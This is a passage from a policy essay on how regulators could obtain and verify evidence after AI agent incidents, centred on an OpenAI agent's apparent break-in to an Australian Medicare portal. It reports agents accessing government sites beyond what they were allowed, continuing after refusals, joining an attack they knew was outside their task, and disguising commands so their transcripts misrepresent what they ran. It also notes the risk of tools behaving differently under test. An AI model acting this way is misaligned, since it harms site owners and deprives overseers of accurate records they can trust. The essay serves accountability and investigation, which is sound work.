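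The missing logs matter because people disagree about whether this was a hack. Martin examined archived copies of the portal's code and found that it sent visitors to an address that required no login. The portal also routinely saved chart images in a temporary folder, which might explain reports that the agent had written files to the server. OpenAI's email, which became public a few days after Martin's article, describes the server carrying out the agent's instructions and holding a test file. An open address explains how the agent got in without a password, but it doesn't explain either of these. The email is the company's summary, and only logs of the agent's actual requests would settle the question.

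**Format documentation** would show investigators what OpenAI records about a run and which time zone its timestamps use. Some accounts date the breach to June 18 and others to June 19, probably because 4am in Canberra was 6pm the previous day in Universal Time. An analyst who didn't know the log's time zone could be ten hours off when looking for the matching entries in Services Australia's server logs.

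With **viewing software and the run's transcript**, investigators could probably answer the main question. In a simplified case, a request for the report "spending-2025" is ordinary use, while a request that puts a system command where the report's name belongs is an attack. The transcript should contain each request and the server's reply. If Services Australia kept its own logs, investigators could check the requests against a record that OpenAI never controlled.

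Finding out whether the agent's run was an isolated case takes much more work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified six Australian government sites by early October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data and has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. Australia could not sensibly repeat a search of that size, but it could ask for the search criteria, a list of the results and a random sample of the runs that the search did not flag.

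**Reasoning text** would help show what the agent thought it was doing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests. The agent may have written that access was forbidden and continued anyway, or it may have treated the refusals as a technical fault. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found agents that recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. OpenAI was running the Medicare agent internally, so if it kept the run, it should have the original reasoning text and would not have to rely on a customer's encrypted copy.

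**Replay** would help investigators work out how to prevent break-ins. They would need a mock portal, built from archived pages and the responses in the transcript, because nobody should rerun the agent against a live government website. They could then show the agent a vague error message in 200 runs and a clear notice that access is forbidden in another 200. If there were 60 break-ins with the vague message and 5 with the clear notice, both OpenAI and people who run websites could use that result. If there were 60 in each set, better notices would do little to prevent break-ins.

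**Interpretability tools** might detect signs that the agent represented the access as forbidden, or suspected a test, even if it wrote neither down. Nobody could say how reliable those signs were, and they would not change what Services Australia had to repair. **A copy of the weights** would add even less, since OpenAI can run the experiments on its own computers under supervision. With a copy, the Australian government would also have to guard against the theft of an internal model that lacks the usual safeguards.

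Once a regulator had the reasoning text, anything further would add much less to its understanding of what happened in the Medicare breach. Rerunning the system would still help it prevent another breach, but demands beyond that would add less. Interpretability tools would be worth the trouble mainly if the transcript and the reruns pointed to different explanations.

None of the six demands would explain why Services Australia heard about the breach almost three months late. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. To check that answer, a regulator would need ordinary internal emails and interviews. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

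### Checking a tool that the developer supplies

An investigator who uses the developer's software is relying on the company under investigation. Explanation software can be made to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built discriminatory classifiers that looked harmless when examined with two popular explanation tools.

The regulator can test a search tool on records whose contents it already knows. It could set up a decoy website, send the developer's agent there on an ordinary-looking task, and log every request that arrives. Later it would ask the developer to find the session and would compare the result with its own log. If the regulator plants 30 such sessions, a tool that misses 10% of relevant records at random has only about a 4% chance of finding them all (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so finding all 30 is fairly good evidence that the tool misses less than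 10%. The planted sessions have to look like real ones. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, and a search tool could also treat recognisable test records differently.

Testing an interpretability tool requires models with known faults, because there is no record of a model's true motives to check the results against. A third party could plant a behaviour in some models, leave others alone, and have the developer's staff apply the tool without knowing which is which. The clean models are essential because they show how often the tool raises false alarms. Suppose it flags 8 of 10 faulty models and 3 of 10 clean ones. If regulators then examine 100 models, of which 10 have the fault, the tool will flag 8 faulty models and 27 clean ones at those rates, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms will be correct. The tool may do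 worse on faults that nobody planted.

A second implementation is a strong and quite cheap check on a log viewer. An independent programmer writes a basic reader from the format documentation, runs both programs on the same thousand records and investigates every difference. But two programs written from the same wrong specification will produce the same wrong output, just as two companies agreed on the wrong description of USAir 5050's recorder. Someone also has to compare a random sample with the raw data and, where possible, with records that the developer does not hold. Such records exist for the OpenAI agents. Martin reports that the research lab Transluce traced their probing of several websites through a public scanning service.

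Outside records are also the best protection against an agent falsifying its own transcript. Viewing software can't fix this problem, because even a perfect viewer would show only the falsified record. METR's investigators found that OpenAI's agents had worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such substitutions, all of them small in scale.

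A regulator could demand sworn statements about matters that tests can't check. A named engineer could state which version of the tool the regulator received, whether the company's own staff use the same version, and what the tool is known to leave out. If OpenAI had provided a sworn inventory of its search tools at the start, its dispute with the publishers would have been easier to resolve. Penalties for lying don't prevent honest mistakes, so sworn statements can only supplement the tests.

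### Prescribing a readable format in advance

The law could avoid much of this by requiring every developer to keep logs in a format that anyone can open, much as the SEC now requires of brokers. Investigators could then use their own software from the start, compare several companies' logs, and combine records from an agent that runs on more than one company's systems.

Agents change much faster than brokers' records, though. The amendment to the US rule on car recorders shows how long it can take to add a few seconds of data to a list. A format that lawmakers drafted in 2024 would probably not have covered messages that agents leave each other in a package repository, as OpenAI's did. A detailed format also encourages companies to record only what it requires.

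ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on AI system logging, is one of two attempts under way at a common format. It is at the stage where national standards bodies vote and comment, and European standards bodies are working on it in parallel to support the AI Act's logging rules. The draft's published scope covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events, and a supporting information model, which sets out the kinds of facts a log contains and how they relate. An information model can leave each company free to choose its own file layout, so two systems could both conform and still need different software to read their logs. A logging standard also doesn't oblige anyone to hand over a log, decrypt it or keep the model that produced it.

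OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is closer to a working format. Its conventions for generative AI set common names for details such as the model the customer requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the random seed, the tool called and the number of tokens. With these names, an analyst could tell at once that two companies' logs both record a tool call. In early 2026 the project still labelled the conventions "in development", so the names could change.

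The main gap in these conventions is deliberate. Software that follows them does not record the text of messages or the arguments of tool calls unless someone switches this on, because that content can be large and sensitive. With the default settings, the bank agent's log would show that it called the payment tool and when, but not the account number it used. Even with everything switched on, the conventions do not link an individual argument to the document it came from, so in-3 would remain unexplained. They also can't make encrypted reasoning readable.

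A sensible compromise is to prescribe a short set of core fields and let developers record anything else in any form, as long as they document it with each release. The core fields would be the time and time zone, the exact model version, the agent's identity, each tool call with its arguments and result, the source of any argument that moves money or grants access, and the identity of any other agent that gave instructions. Investigators would then have a usable timeline immediately, and developers could still change the design of the rest of the log.

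### Who would do the reading

A regulator's own staff have legal powers and answer to the public, so they are the natural choice to lead an investigation. The main argument against relying on them alone is that they may lack the necessary skills. Experts on large models are scarce and expensive, and an agency that sees two serious incidents a year will struggle to keep them busy. Services Australia's cybersecurity team confirmed the weakness in its own portal within a few days of reading OpenAI's email, but judging whether a rerun of an OpenAI model was a fair test requires different skills.

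An agency could instead appoint outside experts case by case, as the European Commission and Ofcom can. But many of these experts depend on developers for access or research funding. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation apart from the free credits, yet it acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of its judgment calls. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and planned remedies, and it could redact any non-public information.

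METR was candid about these limits and stands by its conclusions. But the scope left out a question the public would probably want answered. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, starting in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. A statutory appointment would let the regulator set the scope and decide on redactions, though the experts might still want the company's goodwill for their next project.

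Government AI institutes have more of the necessary skills than most regulators. The UK AI Security Institute tests unreleased models, but under voluntary arrangements. If it also gathered evidence for fines, developers might give it less access, and the public would lose some of its best early warnings. An institute may also learn of an incident too late. Information Age reported that Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Seconding an institute's staff to the regulator for a particular case, under the regulator's powers, would reduce the conflict between voluntary testing and enforcement but not remove it.

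In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier developers. This would help with reading records, because someone who already works in the building knows the tools, can notice gaps in a log and can ask for a model version to be saved before anyone deletes it. US bank regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks for similar reasons. A common objection is that examiners who spend years in one company start to see its problems as the company does. Rotating them helps, but it loses some of the familiarity that made them useful. Evaluators inside a few large developers would also be no help with an incident at a small one, and would see little of what deployers such as the bank do with the model.

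A regulator could also require regular audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check developers' safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest, which remains an aspiration, is continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. An auditor could test the log viewer and check the format documentation every year, so that both would be usable when an incident occurred. But auditors whom developers choose and pay have an incentive to be lenient, as cases in financial auditing have shown. An audit also assesses a company's general practices and may never examine the run that went wrong.

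METR's call for independent root-cause investigations fits the need better because it deals with particular incidents, but the most thorough investigations could be very expensive. For these, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model changes, and repeating a large training run to do so could cost more than the rest of the investigation. That expense may be justified after a disaster, but it would be far out of proportion to a wrong payment.

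The most workable arrangement is probably for a small permanent team at the regulator to run every investigation and bring in experts for replay and interpretation. Auditors or resident evaluators would check the tools beforehand. This keeps the legal decisions with a public body and uses scarce specialists only for work that needs them.

### The elements of a workable duty

The *trigger* should have two parts. A reportable incident, such as unauthorised access to someone else's computers, would automatically oblige the developer to preserve the relevant records. To demand anything more, the regulator would have to make a written request that names the open question. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. A reporting rule would have shortened the wait in the Medicare case, but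 without a duty to supply evidence, a regulator would have only the company's account.

The regulator should be able to obtain documentation, viewing software and the relevant transcripts in any reportable incident. It should be able to obtain reasoning text whenever the model's choices are in question, including by sending the developer encrypted passages from a deployer to decrypt. To request a replay, it should have to explain briefly what it wants to test. To request the use of interpretability tools, it should need an expert's opinion that they could help. To obtain a copy of the weights, it should need a court order and proof that supervised access has failed or can't work. The developer would have to use and explain the tools it has, but not invent new ones. "We don't know" should be an acceptable answer about activations if it is true.

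*Deadlines* can be short for demands that take little work to meet. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI discovered on September 29 that its agents had entered a New South Wales government site, and informed the state after a 48-hour review. A regulator could reasonably give a developer 24 hours to preserve records, five working days to supply documentation and the transcript, ten to supply reasoning text, and 30 to have a replay running. It should welcome partial answers before then. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it is better to inform people with partial information.

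Without *retention*, the rest of the duty would be useless. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to document the Medicare breach, and the New South Wales access in June went unnoticed for at least 13 weeks. If the company had deleted the records of these runs after 30 days, the default for some customer records, nobody could have reconstructed either case. Two years would be a prudent minimum for keeping the transcripts of agents that can act outside the developer's systems, the keys to any encrypted text in those transcripts, and every model version the agents used.

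Keeping the model versions is affordable. A developer that released 50 versions a year, each taking up two terabytes, would hold 200 terabytes after two years. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, storage would cost $5,000 a month. Protecting the copies from theft would cost more, but the developer has to protect its current model anyway. Transcripts can cost much more to store. At the same price, OpenAI's 50 petabytes would cost $1.25 million a month, so a rule might allow developers to delete the records of agents that had no access to outside systems.

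The developer should pay for documentation, viewing software and decryption, since it chose the format and the encryption. It should also pay for a replay, up to a cap that depends on its size. The regulator should pay for its own experts and any open-ended research, because otherwise it could order months of speculative analysis at no cost to itself. If it finds a violation, it should recover the money from the developer.

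*Confidentiality* rules need to protect the developer's secrets without giving it control of the findings. OpenAI allowed METR to publish no more than 30 passages of original reasoning text, and METR paraphrased others. The developer should be able to ask for redactions like these, but the regulator should decide whether to accept them and state publicly whether anything important is missing. METR put such a statement at the front of its report. Customers' private data would stay out of the published version unless the customers agreed.

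The penalty for delay has to cost a developer more than compliance would. The Schatz–Warner bill's maximum of $250,000 per violation per day is half of what OpenAI says it spends daily on reviewing its own records. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU, adjusts better to a company's size. If a developer destroys a record or refuses to make it readable, a court should be able to presume that the record would have supported the case against the developer. Penalties for knowingly false statements should also apply to the individuals who sign them. The size of a fine should depend on what the agent and the developer did, not on how bad the reasoning text looks.
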